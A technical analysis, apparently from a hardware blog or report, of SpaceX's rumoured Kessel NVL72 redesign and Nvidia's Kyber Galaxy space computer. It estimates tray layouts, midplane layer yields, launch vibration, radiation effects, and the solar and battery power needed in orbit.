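Some descriptions of Kessel give it a horizontal layout and a height of 9U (40 cm), but the source of these details is unclear. IT之家, 格隆汇, 财联社 and ServerNews give no dimensions for the machine and don't describe the layout as horizontal. ServerNews summarizes the Tom's Hardware article at length, so that article is probably not the source either. The figure may come from a drawing or a separate post. Until someone identifies the source, the 9U figure is less reliable than the tray and layer counts, which come from a named research firm.

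Taken literally, the back-to-back description would make the 27-tray machine 18U tall, twice the 9U height, because the 18 compute trays would form one column with the nine switch trays behind them. To get to 9U, SpaceX would have to change the arrangement again. Two fairly simple options are to put the compute trays side by side in nine rows of two, or to stand all the trays on edge, like the blades in Kyber. No published account describes either arrangement, so both are inferences from the tray counts.

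The dimensions below assume that every tray is 1U thick, 44 cm wide and 80 cm deep. The width is about that of a standard 19-inch tray without its mounting flanges. The depth is a guess, set at two-thirds of the standard cabinet's depth to leave room for cables, pipes and the busbar. The dimensions exclude the thickness of the midplane and any outer case.

| Arrangement | Height | Width | Depth | Volume |
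|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 trays in one column | 27U (120 cm) | 44 cm | 80 cm | 0.42 m³ |
| Compute trays in one column, switch trays behind | 18U (80 cm) | 44 cm | 160 cm | 0.56 m³ |
| Compute trays in nine rows of two, switch trays behind | 9U (40 cm) | 88 cm | 160 cm | 0.56 m³ |
| Compute trays on edge in a row of 18, switch trays behind | About 10U (44 cm) | 80 cm | 160 cm | 0.56 m³ |

The nine rows of two come to exactly 9U. Trays standing on edge are about 4 cm too tall, so SpaceX would have to make them roughly a tenth narrower, and slightly more to leave room for a case. This is feasible if SpaceX designs its own circuit boards, as SemiAnalysis reports.

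The on-edge arrangement is the 18U machine lying on its side. Nothing in a satellite has to stand on a floor, so either side can count as the height. A height of about 9U could just be the length of the short side.

Each of these arrangements takes up a third more volume than a plain column of the same 27 trays, because the nine switch trays fill only half of the space behind the 18 compute trays. The empty half, about 0.14 cubic metres, could hold power converters or pumps. The midplane removes the cable bundles and makes the package flatter, but it doesn't make the trays smaller.

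This is also why comparing 9U with 48U is misleading. If SpaceX has moved the power shelves and management switches out of the box, its 9U should be compared with the 27U that the trays take up in the standard rack. The height then differs by a factor of three instead of more than five. A ground version would still need power shelves somewhere.

Kyber Galaxy, the space version of the NVL72 that Nvidia announced in December, provides a rough check. TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) gives its size as one-third of the standard rack's. The standard cabinet occupies 1.66 cubic metres, so a third is 0.55, almost the same as the 0.56 in the table. The match is partly luck, since trays 70 cm deep would give 30% of the cabinet's volume and trays 90 cm deep would give 38%. The check also matters only if the two machines have similar layouts. But it does rule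 out reading 9U as the height of a box with the standard rack's footprint, because that box would have less than a fifth of the rack's volume. To have a third, a 9U box would need to cover about 1.4 square metres, nearly twice the rack's floor area.

### Which arrangement is more likely

Kyber is a precedent for standing the trays on edge, and SpaceX could borrow much of its layout.

Trays on edge would also make the connections shorter. Suppose the switch trays sit in the center behind the compute trays, and each connection runs between the middles of two trays. With the compute trays in rows of two, every signal travels 22 cm sideways and then up or down to a switch tray, for an average of about 35 cm. With the trays on edge, the average is about 22 cm. The longest runs are similar, at 58 and 56 cm. The advantage of trays on edge is modest, because designers could shorten the connections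 in the rows of two by moving the connectors toward the inner ends of the trays. Both arrangements have much shorter connections than the spine of the standard rack, where the cables average about 65 cm, but a signal fades faster in a circuit board than in a cable.

In a third possible arrangement, nine switch trays would lie flat behind 18 upright compute trays, crossed as in the Cray EX. This would fit the height better than the on-edge row, because nine flat trays make a stack of exactly 9U. The switch trays would have to be 80 cm wide to reach all 18 compute trays. Most signals could go nearly straight through the board, so it is hard to see why it would need the reported 84 layers. That many layers suggests that many pairs have to run sideways, which favors one of the other two arrangements.

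In the standard rack, power, coolant and NVLink signals all enter a compute tray from behind, so in any of these arrangements a midplane across the whole back would block the busbar and the coolant pipes. SpaceX could leave gaps beside the board, cut openings in it, or bring the pipes and power in from the front. Each option takes some space that is not included in the table.

The ground version is also too deep for the standard 1.2 m cabinet. Its trays are 80 cm deep, so two placed back to back would stick out by 40 cm, and SpaceX would need a deeper cabinet or shorter trays. Shorter compute trays are plausible for orbit, because the front half of each tray holds parts that one satellite may not need. The 18 trays have 144 network cards for traffic with other racks, and a satellite with one NVL72 has no other racks beside it. Shortening the compute trays to 40 cm would make the machine 1.2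 m deep and reduce its volume to about a quarter of the standard cabinet's.

### Why fewer layers would help

Midplane problems have reportedly delayed Kyber. Kessel's midplane has 84 layers, according to SemiAnalysis, while the earlier Kyber plan called for 156. By comparison, high-end server motherboards have 15 to 20 layers, according to ServerNews.

If each layer comes out right with probability p, and defects in different layers are independent, the expected yield of boards with n layers is pⁿ. The percentages below illustrate this formula and are not factory data.

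| Chance that one layer is good | 20 layers | 78 layers | 84 layers | 156 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 92% | 92% | 86% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 68% | 66% | 46% |
| 99% | 82% | 46% | 43% | 21% |

At a 99.5% yield per layer, a manufacturer would have to start about 1.5 boards for every good 84-layer board and about 2.2 for every good 156-layer board. The layer count matters much less if the process is very reliable, as in the top row.

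The formula probably overestimates waste. If a manufacturer pressed Kessel's midplane together from three 28-layer boards, as 龙 describes for Kyber's, and each layer had a 99.5% chance of being good, each board would have an 87% chance of being good. The manufacturer could test the boards before pressing them together and throw away only the bad ones. Some faults would still appear later, for example if the boards didn't line up when pressed.

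A larger board also gives defects more places to occur. In either of the two likelier 9U arrangements, the midplane would be at most 88 by 40 cm, or 0.35 square metres, while Tom's Hardware put Kyber's at nearly one square metre. If 0.5% of layers fail at one square metre and defects are spread evenly, about 0.18% would fail at 0.35 square metres, and the yield of an 84-layer board would rise from 66% to 86%. That is as large a gain as going from 156 layers to 84. 财联社 also describes Kessel as an attempt to make the midplane manufacturable by shrinking it. But SpaceX would have to fit the same 5,184 pairs into about a third of the area, which requires finer traces and tighter connectors, and these cause defects too.

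### Whether Kyber's board really had 156 layers

The comparison with 156 layers is doubtful, because accounts from July described Kyber's midplane as having 78 layers. If so, Kessel's 84-layer board would be slightly harder to make than Kyber's.

The pair count gives some reason to prefer the lower figure. Kessel's board and each of Kyber's carry 5,184 pairs. If half of the layers carry signals, Kessel's 84-layer board has about 123 pairs per signal layer, while a Kyber board would have about 133 with 78 layers but only 66 with 156. It would be odd for Nvidia to need almost twice as many layers as Kessel for the same number of connections. The difference largely disappears if 156 is the total for Kyber's two midplanes.

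But SemiAnalysis presented the lower layer count as a real change, saying that fewer layers make the board more practical to manufacture but require a better material. This makes sense if Kessel's designers are packing more pairs into each layer. Traces then have to be narrower, and narrow traces have more resistance, so the designers need to reduce losses elsewhere. If so, Nvidia might have raised Kyber's layer count after July to improve its signals, and Kessel's designers would be using a better material to solve the same problem.

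Neither explanation is certain. The claim that Kessel's board is much easier to make than Kyber's depends on the 156 figure, but the advantages of a smaller board and a single midplane don't.

### The M10 material

The better material is M10, a grade of copper-clad laminate. Laminates of this kind are sheets of insulation and copper foil used to make circuit boards. M10 absorbs less of a fast signal than the M9 planned for Kyber.

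财联社 writes that M10 will almost certainly cost more. M10 could also reduce the yield, at least at first, because manufacturers have less experience with it. The advantage of having fewer layers is fairly easy to lose. If 0.5% of M9 layers fail, 46% of 156-layer boards are good. The yield of an 84-layer M10 board would be the same if 0.93% of its layers failed, a little under twice the M9 rate.

According to Ming-Chi Kuo, Nvidia's own M10 backplane would not reach mass production until the second half of 2027, and SpaceX's computer is due to fly in the fourth quarter of that year. If SpaceX gets M10 boards on the same schedule, it will have at most a few months to build the computer, test it and install it in a satellite.

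SpaceX could tolerate a low yield for the first few satellites, though. If only one board in ten were good, it could order a hundred and have enough for ten satellites. Data centers need thousands of boards, so the ground version depends far more on a high yield.

### What SpaceX would buy from Nvidia

SpaceX plans to buy GPUs, CPUs, switches and network components directly from Nvidia and most other parts from other companies, according to 财联社. 格隆汇 reports that SpaceX would not buy Nvidia's L6 assemblies, the industry term for finished circuit boards with their chips in place. SpaceX would presumably commission its own versions of the 36 boards that hold the GPUs and CPUs.

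Whoever designs those boards also chooses the parts that go on and around them, which 格隆汇 lists as the bare circuit boards, connectors, power supply and cooling. Nvidia keeps a list of approved vendors for such parts, and SpaceX would replace it with its own. The boards also affect the size of the machine. Nvidia's are made to fit its own trays, so a company that wants narrower or shorter trays needs different boards.

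Chinese headlines called this rack-level "de-Nvidia-ization." The term is accurate only for the rack, because SpaceX would still need as many Nvidia chips as before.

SpaceX has a strong reason to care about the price of parts. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, another SemiAnalysis report, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) wrote on 3 November that the company had raised its 2027 target to about 13 gigawatts of data center capacity, with 3.6 gigawatts already under construction. At Nvidia's ratio of 40,000 GPUs per 100 megawatts, 13 gigawatts would be enough for about 72,000 NVL72 systems. 格隆汇 reports that Morgan Stanley expects limits on chips, power and financing to keep SpaceX to slightly more than 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027, which would still be enough for about 45,000 systems. Nobody has said how many of these would be Kessel, but at such volumes a small saving on each machine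 would pay for a lot of engineering.

A midplane simplifies assembly because workers no longer have to install thousands of cables, but ServerNews doubts that it will reduce manufacturing costs, since the board is expensive. The project makes economic sense only if SpaceX saves more on cables and on parts it buys for itself than it spends on the board. If ServerNews is right, most of the saving that Musk promised in August has to come from the purchasing plan.

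The plan also makes SpaceX responsible for problems that Nvidia now handles. Nvidia and its manufacturing partners make sure the parts work together before a customer buys a finished rack. With Kessel, SpaceX would have to design and test the system, control its quality and manage the suppliers, and it could not repair a fault that appeared only after launch. NVLink is likely to be the hardest part, because its two-way signaling tolerates very little timing error. SpaceX would have to make it work on all 5,184 pairs of a new board, through traces of many different lengths.

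Large cloud companies have done similar work before, but it has not always made the machines smaller. ServerNews has reported that Amazon Web Services gave up some of the compactness of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 to depend less on Nvidia. SpaceX is trying both to gain independence and to make the machine smaller.

财联社 points out that under this arrangement Nvidia would sell the same chips for each system but lose the sale of the surrounding boards, along with some influence over the companies that supply parts for them. ServerNews adds that other large customers might copy SpaceX. Nvidia would then lose more board sales, but it could also keep those customers on its chips at a time when many of them are developing their own. They are unlikely to follow unless Kessel works and is clearly better than the rack Nvidia already sells. SemiAnalysis itself left open whether shrinking the midplane is enough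 to make Kessel practical.

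## Kyber Galaxy in December 2026 and the fit inside a satellite

On 1 December 2026, twenty days after SemiAnalysis described Kessel, Nvidia announced a space computer called Kyber Galaxy at its GTC conference in Washington, D.C. Nvidia presented it as a version of the Vera Rubin NVL72 designed with SpaceX. It has the same number of processors as Kessel and the same kind of midplane. Nvidia said in its press release that the two companies would also produce a reference architecture that other space companies could build on. The first systems will go into SpaceX's Starmind satellites. Other spacecraft may carry the platform later, according to Wall (2026) in *The heart of Starmind*.

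### What Nvidia announced

Kyber Galaxy keeps the standard rack's 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. A midplane connects 18 compute blades to nine switch blades, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026). NVIDIA (2026) gave its mass and volume as targets in a technical blog post.

| Feature | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs | Design |
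| Blades | 18 compute, 9 switch, one midplane | Design |
| Volume | One-third of the ground system's | Target |
| Mass | One-third of the ground system's, or about 0.5 tons | Target |
| Peak performance | Up to 3.6 exaflops at NVFP4 precision | Nvidia's projection |
| First launch | 2027 | Plan |
| Power draw and dimensions | – | Not disclosed |

None of these figures is a published measurement of a finished machine. Ian Buck, the Nvidia vice president in charge of large-scale computing, gave the half-ton figure at a briefing reported by TechSpot. A third of the standard rack's 1.8 tons would be 0.6 tons, so either Buck was rounding or the design is slightly lighter than the target.

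The half ton probably doesn't include the radiators and solar arrays, though TechSpot found this unclear. GeekRadar says the one-third targets cover only the compute package. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit*, reports that SpaceX will provide the solar arrays, cooling and communications while Nvidia supplies the computer. At half a ton, the computer would be about 14% to 22% of the satellite's estimated mass after the July revision, compared with 50% to 79% for the standard rack.

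An exaflop is a billion billion arithmetic operations per second. NVFP4 is Nvidia's format for storing numbers in four bits each, with a scale factor shared by every 16 numbers. Dividing 3.6 exaflops by 72 gives 50 petaflops per GPU, the same figure Nvidia advertised for Rubin chips on the ground, so Nvidia is not planning a slower chip for orbit. But this is a peak figure, and according to GeekRadar, the design notes include no sustained performance figure for a working satellite.

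Some press accounts differ from Nvidia's. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Develops Orbital Kyber Galaxy System for SpaceX's 2027 Launch* (2026) gives 32 CPUs and compares the machine's size with that of a Kyber rack. Nvidia's figure of 36 CPUs is more credible because it works out to two for each of the 18 compute blades, while 32 doesn't divide evenly among them. Nvidia also compares Kyber Galaxy's size with that of the ground version of the NVL72, not a Kyber rack, which holds twice as many GPUs.

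AiSeek's *Kyber Galaxy pairs 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs* (2026) says the machine keeps the same computing density in a third of the space, which, taken literally, would mean a third of the computing power. Nvidia's figures imply the same computing power in a third of the space, or three times the density.

The blog post also says Kyber Galaxy will bring the performance of a smaller system, the Vera Rubin NVL4, to orbit. Going by Nvidia's naming, the NVL4 has four GPUs, the same number as one compute blade. It might suit companies whose satellites can't power or cool 72 GPUs.

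The launch date is the least certain item in the table. TechSpot reports that Nvidia's release offers features on a "when-and-if-available" basis and gives no firm delivery date. According to Faisal, the FCC approved SpaceX's request for up to a million satellites a week before the announcement, but the companies have not disclosed prices, satellite numbers or a timetable for commercial use.

### Whether Kessel and Kyber Galaxy are one machine

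Neither company has publicly confirmed a link between the two names. The close match between the physical descriptions is weaker evidence of a link than it looks, because any version of the standard NVL72 that kept Nvidia's trays would have the same 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs, 18 compute trays and nine switch trays. The midplane is the only major feature the two machines share that the standard rack lacks, and Nvidia was already developing one for Kyber.

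The circumstantial evidence is more persuasive. In August, Musk described a single simplified computer for both the ground and orbit, and the first Starmind satellites are to carry one NVL72 each. SpaceX would have little reason to develop a midplane for 5,184 pairs of conductors on its own while helping Nvidia develop another for the same chips and satellite.

The main difficulty with identifying Kyber Galaxy as Kessel is who designs the machine and buys its parts. SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX would buy Nvidia's chips but commission its own boards and choose most of the suppliers, whereas EconoTimes reports that Nvidia reworked the thermal, mechanical and electrical parts for Kyber Galaxy. Nvidia also wants other space companies to use the design, so if Kyber Galaxy is Kessel, SpaceX would be letting potential competitors use a machine it developed partly to reduce its own costs. Kessel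 is also meant for data centers, while Nvidia presents Kyber Galaxy solely as a space computer.

The most likely explanation is that Kessel and Kyber Galaxy share a layout, and perhaps a midplane, but differ in other parts. SpaceX could build the ground version from parts it buys itself, while Nvidia and SpaceX adapt the orbital version to radiation and vacuum. This would fit Musk's statement that SpaceX is "codesigning" Kyber Galaxy, but it is still an inference. The case for a shared midplane would be much stronger if Nvidia disclosed one with 84 layers made of M10.

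A shared design would also let SpaceX test the midplane on the ground first. Without that test, if Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra does slip to 2028 and Kyber Galaxy flies in 2027, Nvidia's first large NVLink midplane could go into service in orbit, where nobody can replace it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra slips to 2028*, copper is the only near-term way to link Nvidia's next GPUs at rack scale, which makes the delayed midplane more important.

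### Checking 9U against one-third of the volume

AiSeek found no absolute dimensions in Nvidia's account, so the 9U height describes only Kessel. If the two machines share a layout, that height should be compatible with the volume target.

Nine units are 19% of 48 in height. A 9U box with a third of the rack's volume must therefore cover more floor than the rack:

(1/3) ÷ (9/48) = 1.78

The standard rack covers 0.72 square metres, so the box would cover about 1.28, for example 88 by 145 cm. (The earlier figure of 1.4 square metres used the cabinet's outer height of 2.3 m instead of the 2.13 m that 48U occupies.)

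Other heights are compatible with the target too:

| Height | Footprint for one-third of the volume | Relative to the standard rack |
|---|---|---|
| 9U (40 cm) | 1.28 m² | 1.8 times |
| 16U (71 cm) | 0.72 m² | The same |
| 18U (80 cm) | 0.64 m² | 0.9 times |
| 27U (120 cm) | 0.43 m² | 0.6 times |

So the check doesn't confirm that Kyber Galaxy is 9U high. But the volume target, a third of the rack's volume, limits the box to 0.51 cubic metres. At the dimensions assumed earlier for Kessel, the 27 trays would take up 0.42 cubic metres, leaving less than a fifth of the box for the midplane, case, pipes and power connections. If the compute and switch blades sit back to back, they could be at most 73 cm deep, and somewhat less with a case around them. That depth seems achievable without smaller processor boards if SpaceX leaves out the network cards.

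### A flat box in a stack of satellites

SpaceX launches its Starlink satellites folded flat and stacked. It has not published AI1's folded dimensions, but stacking AI1 satellites in a similar way would let Starship carry many at once. The number would depend on how thick each folded satellite is.

The comparison between 9U and 48U exaggerates the space saved in a satellite, because SpaceX could lay a standard rack on its side. The rack would then be 60 cm thick, so a 40 cm computer would save 20 cm per satellite, not 1.7 m.

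That is still a useful saving. SpaceX's 2020 guide for Starship customers lists a cargo space about 17 m high, though newer versions of the rocket may differ. A single stack could hold at most 42 satellites with 40 cm bodies, or 28 with 60 cm bodies, before any allowance for frames, solar panels and radiators. With racks lying on their sides, Basenor's estimate of 30 to 50 satellites per launch would not be possible unless SpaceX used more than one stack. The wider footprint is less of a problem because the cargo space is about 8 m across.

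The lowest satellite in the stack has to support all the others during launch. If 30 satellites together weigh 100 tons and the rocket accelerates at three times Earth's gravity, the bottom one must withstand a force equal to the weight of about 290 tons on the ground. Its frame has to carry this load around the computer, and engineers have to mount the computer so that a slight bend in the frame doesn't bend the midplane.

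A low box puts less strain on its own mounts. When the rocket shakes sideways, the turning force on the mounts is the computer's mass times the acceleration times the height of its center of mass. The figures below assume a sideways acceleration of twice Earth's gravity and a center of mass halfway up:

| Computer | Mass | Height of center of mass | Turning force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rack, upright | 1.8 tons | 107 cm | 38 kN·m |
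| Standard rack, on its side | 1.8 tons | 30 cm | 11 kN·m |
| Kyber Galaxy, if 9U high | 0.5 tons | 20 cm | 2 kN·m |

Kyber Galaxy would reduce the turning force by a factor of about five compared with the rack on its side, mostly because it has less mass.

### Launch vibration

A rocket's engines and the air rushing past it shake the payload over a wide range of frequencies. Engineers usually test spacecraft equipment at 20 to 2,000 hertz (cycles per second). A part moves most when the shaking matches its natural frequency, the rate at which it would vibrate after a tap.

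A large circuit board is vulnerable to launch vibration because it is wide and thin. Suppose the midplane measures 88 by 40 cm, is 8 mm thick (about 0.1 mm per layer), and is as stiff as ordinary fiberglass board. Supported only around its edges, it would have a natural frequency of about 80 hertz, well within the launch vibration range. At an acceleration of ten times Earth's gravity, its middle would move about 0.4 mm in each direction.

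A stiffening rib along the middle of the board would raise the natural frequency to about 270 hertz. The same acceleration would then move the board only about 0.03 mm, because the movement falls with the square of the frequency. The rib is a fairly simple solution, but it takes up space that the designers might want for connectors. They would also have to fasten the blades to the frame so that the midplane doesn't carry their weight.

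The connectors are the harder part. Repeated movements of a few hundredths of a millimetre can wear through the thin gold plating on a contact and expose metal that corrodes, which makes the resistance rise or become erratic. Each of the 5,184 pairs has two conductors and passes through a connector on each face of the midplane, which makes 20,736 contacts, not counting those for grounding. NVLink's fast two-way signals have little tolerance for a poor contact.

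The midplane eliminates the loose cables in the standard spine, but it doesn't reduce the number of contacts, since those cables also plug in at both ends. A cable that can move during launch may rub through its insulation or pull on its joints. Spacecraft builders prevent this by tying cables down at short intervals, so a space computer could still use cables. But tying down 5,000 of them takes time, and the ties and brackets add weight.

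Electronic Design's *Taking the Data Center to the Next Level* calls the board connections in Nvidia's ground hardware "more rugged". This is only modest evidence that Kyber Galaxy is rugged, because the description appears to refer to the small board inside a compute tray and the article doesn't cite a vibration test. Nvidia has not published vibration results for Kyber Galaxy either.

### Materials in a vacuum

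Plastics, adhesives and circuit boards contain small amounts of solvent, water and other substances that evaporate in a vacuum, a process called outgassing. The vapor can settle on colder surfaces nearby, which on a Starmind satellite could include the optics of the laser links, the solar panels and the radiators.

TechSpot reports that Nvidia uses low-outgassing materials. Laboratories usually screen for outgassing with the ASTM E595 test, heating a sample to 125°C in a vacuum for 24 hours. The sample customarily passes if it loses no more than 1% of its mass and no more than 0.1% of its mass condenses on a plate kept at 25°C.

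Even materials that pass can leave a noticeable film if there is enough of them. If a computer contained 50 kg of plastics and laminates that barely met the limit, up to 50 grams could condense, enough to cover 50 square metres with a layer about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The actual amount would depend on the temperature and where the vapor escaped. Engineers can bake the parts in a vacuum before launch to remove much of what would otherwise evaporate.

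The midplane can reduce outgassing by replacing two miles of insulated cable, although the plastics in high-speed cables often outgas very little. It also adds a thick board made of a new laminate. Manufacturers developed the M10 laminate to carry fast signals, and good electrical performance doesn't guarantee low outgassing. Nvidia hasn't said whether Kyber Galaxy uses M10, and it hasn't released outgassing data for the board.

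### Radiation

AI1's planned orbit, about 600 km up and close to the poles, lies mostly below the belts of charged particles around the Earth. But it crosses the polar regions, where the planet's magnetic field gives less protection, and an area over the South Atlantic where the inner belt comes unusually close. The particles affect electronics in three main ways:

- **Total dose:** Charge builds up in a chip's insulating layers over months or years. The chip becomes slower or leaks more current, and eventually fails.
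- **Single-event upset:** One particle changes a stored bit from 0 to 1 or the reverse, without lasting damage to the chip.
- **Latch-up:** One particle opens an unintended path for current through the chip, which can burn out unless a protective circuit quickly cuts the power.

Nvidia says Kyber Galaxy tolerates radiation and recovers from single-event upsets, but it hasn't explained how. Redesigning the Rubin chip for space would be slow and expensive, so the more likely methods are shielding, automatic correction of memory errors, and software that restarts a GPU after a fault.

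Upsets will be frequent because the machine has so much memory. Its GPUs hold 20.7 terabytes, or about 166 trillion bits. Even if each bit flipped once in a billion years on average, the machine would have about 450 flips a day. Error-correcting memory, which data center GPUs already have, stores extra bits that let the hardware find and reverse most flips. An upset in a processor's control circuits is harder to correct and may require a restart.

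NVLink makes each restart more disruptive because when all 72 GPUs run one model, a fault in one can stop the work on the others. If each GPU had to restart once every 72 days, the whole machine would stop about once a day. A ten-minute restart would hardly matter, since it would take 0.7% of the day, but a two-hour restart would waste 8%. GeekRadar therefore treats the frequency of interruptions as the useful question for anyone with work waiting to run.

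Google's tests of its own AI chip give some idea of how the total radiation dose would affect Kyber Galaxy. In 2025, Google exposed a Trillium TPU to a proton beam for Project Suncatcher, its plan for computing satellites. The chip's high-bandwidth memory was the most sensitive part, but it showed irregularities only after 2,000 rad, a unit of absorbed radiation. Google expected a shielded chip to receive about 750 rad over five years in a similar orbit. The result is encouraging for Rubin GPUs, which also use high-bandwidth memory, but theirs is a newer generation and may respond differently.

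Nvidia says its products have been used for AI computing in orbit since 2018, from small Jetson computers to Hopper GPUs, the generation before Blackwell. This shows that individual chips can work in space, but it is much weaker evidence that 72 GPUs that depend on one another can.

A smaller package needs less shielding. A layer of aluminum 3 mm thick weighs about 8 kg per square metre, so covering the standard cabinet would take about 79 kg, while covering a 9U box with a third of the volume would take about 36 kg. The reduction comes entirely from the smaller volume, because a flat box has more surface than a cube of the same volume.

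### No technician to replace a part

When a part fails in orbit, the operators can only restart it or work around it. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faulty GPU memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. At that rate, a machine with 72 GPUs would have six or seven such faults a year, even without launch vibration or radiation. A restart clears some of these faults, but others are permanent.

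How much the satellite loses depends on which part fails. The figures below assume that Kyber Galaxy connects its GPUs and switches as the standard NVL72 does:

| Permanent failure | What the machine loses |
|---|---|
| One pair of conductors | At most one of a single GPU's 36 NVLink connections |
| One compute blade | 4 of 72 GPUs (6%) |
| One switch blade | 4 of every GPU's 36 NVLink connections (11%) |
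| The whole midplane | All NVLink traffic between blades |

The machine could survive the first three failures if its software can route traffic around the damage, as the standard rack does while staff replace a switch tray. SpaceX could also run its models on 64 GPUs and keep the other eight in reserve, which would reduce peak performance by 11% but allow two compute blades to fail without further loss.

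The midplane has no spare. If it failed completely, the payload would at best become 18 separate computers, each with four GPUs, too few to hold the largest AI models. Even that would require power and data connections that bypass the midplane. Without them, the whole payload would stop working, even if the rest of the satellite still worked.

The midplane is less likely to fail completely than to lose a few connections. A passive midplane has no chips, so it can't suffer upsets or latch-up. Its main weakness is probably the copper-plated holes that connect its layers. The insulation expands more than copper when it warms, which stretches the plating, and repeated heating and cooling can crack the plating. Thick boards are especially prone to this. AI1 would stay in sunlight nearly all the time, whereas most satellites in low orbit pass in and out of the Earth's shadow about 15 times a day.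 Changes in the computer's workload may therefore cause more of AI1's temperature swings than the Earth's shadow does.

Some of these cracks and poor contacts would appear early, and SpaceX could find them by shaking each computer, then running it in a vacuum chamber while its temperature rises and falls. These tests would add time and cost to every satellite, but catching a faulty midplane on the ground would mean losing one board instead of possibly losing 72 GPUs and the satellite built to carry them.

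## Powering the package in orbit

Packing the NVL72 into a smaller box barely reduces the electricity it needs. Power draw depends mainly on the chips and how fast they run, and Kyber Galaxy has the same 72 GPUs with the same advertised peak speed. Even if Nvidia cuts the volume by two-thirds, SpaceX will need almost the same area of solar panels.

Leaving parts out can save a few kilowatts. If SpaceX omitted the 144 network cards and each draws 50 watts (an illustrative figure), the computer would need about 7 kW less power, or 3% to 4% less.

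### The area of the solar panels

Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, according to *To Boldly Go*, a SemiAnalysis study of orbital data centers (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026). SpaceX expects to get 250 watts from each square metre of panel, Quartz reported. That is an overall efficiency of 18%. The table also shows the panel area needed at 25% efficiency, or 340 watts per square metre.

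| Power | Area at SpaceX's 250 W/m² | Area at 340 W/m² |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kW (June average for computing) | 480 m² | 353 m² |
| 160 kW (July average) | 640 m² | 470 m² |
| 250 kW (July peak) | 1,000 m² | 735 m² |

At 160 kW, the solar panels cover about 500 times the footprint of a 9U box that meets Nvidia's volume target. Better solar cells would shrink the panels by about a quarter, but making the computer denser would not change their size.

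The panels have to exceed these figures because the satellite also powers pumps, lasers and thrusters, and loses some energy in conversion. Panels also deteriorate in orbit. NASA advises designers of small spacecraft to consider output at the end of a mission as well as at the beginning. If panels rated at 210 kW lost 2% of their output a year, they would supply 190 kW after five years, the service life that Nishball and colleagues assume for an orbital data center.

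The 210 kW rating comes from Engadget's August article *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project*, which also gives a computing average of up to 175 kW. In June the panels were rated at 150 kW. By October the rating was above 250 kW, according to Jin (2026), in *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*, on the Russian technology site iXBT. The design may have grown, or the October figure could be a mix-up with the 250 kW peak for computing. Jin gives a span of more than 75 m, up from 70 m in June. Panels spanning 75 m would have to average at least 13 m in height to provide 1,000 square metres.

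### How the orbit decides time in shadow

Nishball and colleagues write that a satellite in an ordinary low orbit is in sunlight only about 60% of the time. To average 160 kW, it would need panels that produce about 267 kW in sunlight and a battery to power it whenever it is in Earth's shadow.

AI1's planned sun-synchronous orbit avoids most of this. SpaceX calls the solar power there continuous, but Engadget gives 98% of the time, and Nishball and colleagues give up to 35 minutes of shadow a day. If those 35 minutes came all at once, a computer drawing 120 kW would need

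120 kW × 35/60 h = 70 kWh

from the battery. At 160 kW it would need 93 kWh.

The geometry of the orbit suggests instead that the time in shadow is concentrated in one part of the year. A satellite 600 km up that follows the line between day and night stays in full sunlight for about nine months of the year. Because the Earth's axis is tilted, the satellite passes through shadow on every orbit for roughly three months around one of the solstices, for up to about 21 minutes of each 97-minute orbit. In the worst weeks this adds up to five hours a day, far more than 35 minutes, although the yearly average is only about 4% of the time.

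The battery needs about 55 kWh to run the computer at 160 kW through the longest stretch of darkness, which lasts 21 minutes. The panels must recharge it in the remaining 76 minutes while also running the computer, which takes about 204 kW before losses. The 210 kW Engadget reports would be just enough for the July average of 160 kW. It would not be enough for the 175 kW average in those weeks unless the computer ran more slowly.

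Lithium-ion cells last longer if they discharge only partway, which matters because the shadow season brings about 1,400 charging cycles a year. If the satellite uses half of the battery's capacity and each kilogram stores 150 watt-hours, a battery that supplies 55 kWh would weigh about 730 kg. That is more than the half-ton computer, and over half of the mass that Nvidia hopes to save by repackaging the rack.

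Nishball and colleagues assume that the battery supplies the full computing load in shadow. SpaceX could instead let the computer idle and send its work to satellites in sunlight. This would reduce a year's computing by about 4% and might save several hundred kilograms. The battery would still have to power the pumps, communications and heaters, and the computer would have to keep any model in the GPUs' memory or reload it afterward.

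A higher orbit would also help. SpaceX asked for altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km in its *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S*, part of its application to the FCC. Above about 1,400 km, an orbit along the line between day and night has no shadow season, but the satellite would receive more radiation from the inner Van Allen belt. SpaceX also asked for orbits tilted 30 degrees from the equator, where satellites would pass through Earth's shadow on nearly every lap. In those orbits, the AI1 design would need larger panels and a larger battery, or it would do less computing.

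### Average and peak power

The panels need to cover only the average power, but the converters and conductors must handle the peak, even if it lasts only a few minutes.

If the computer draws 250 kW while the panels supply 210 kW, the battery has to supply the other 40 kW, and 70 kWh would last an hour and three-quarters. If the panels supplied only 160 kW, it would last 47 minutes. Afterward the computer has to draw less than the panels produce until the battery has recharged. The battery can therefore cover peaks easily in full sunlight, but in the shadow season the same stored energy also has to power the computer during each pass through shadow.

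The battery alone may not respond well to the fastest swings in power demand, such as those Lockwood describes when GPUs switch on and off in unison during training. Solar panels can handle a sudden drop in demand, since the energy they don't deliver warms the panels. A sudden rise is harder to handle because a panel can supply only so much current in a given amount of light, and its voltage collapses if the computer tries to draw more.

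On the ground, capacitors in the power shelves smooth these swings. They store only 8 watt-hours per rack, and a 70 kWh battery holds nearly 9,000 times as much. But capacitors can release energy faster than a battery, so a satellite without the shelves would probably need capacitors elsewhere.

### Running the NVL72 on less power

The July average of 160 kW is 89% of the roughly 180 kW that a standard NVL72 draws in its power-saving mode and about 73% of the 220 kW it draws at full performance. For long training runs, SpaceX would therefore have to slow the chips or turn some off.

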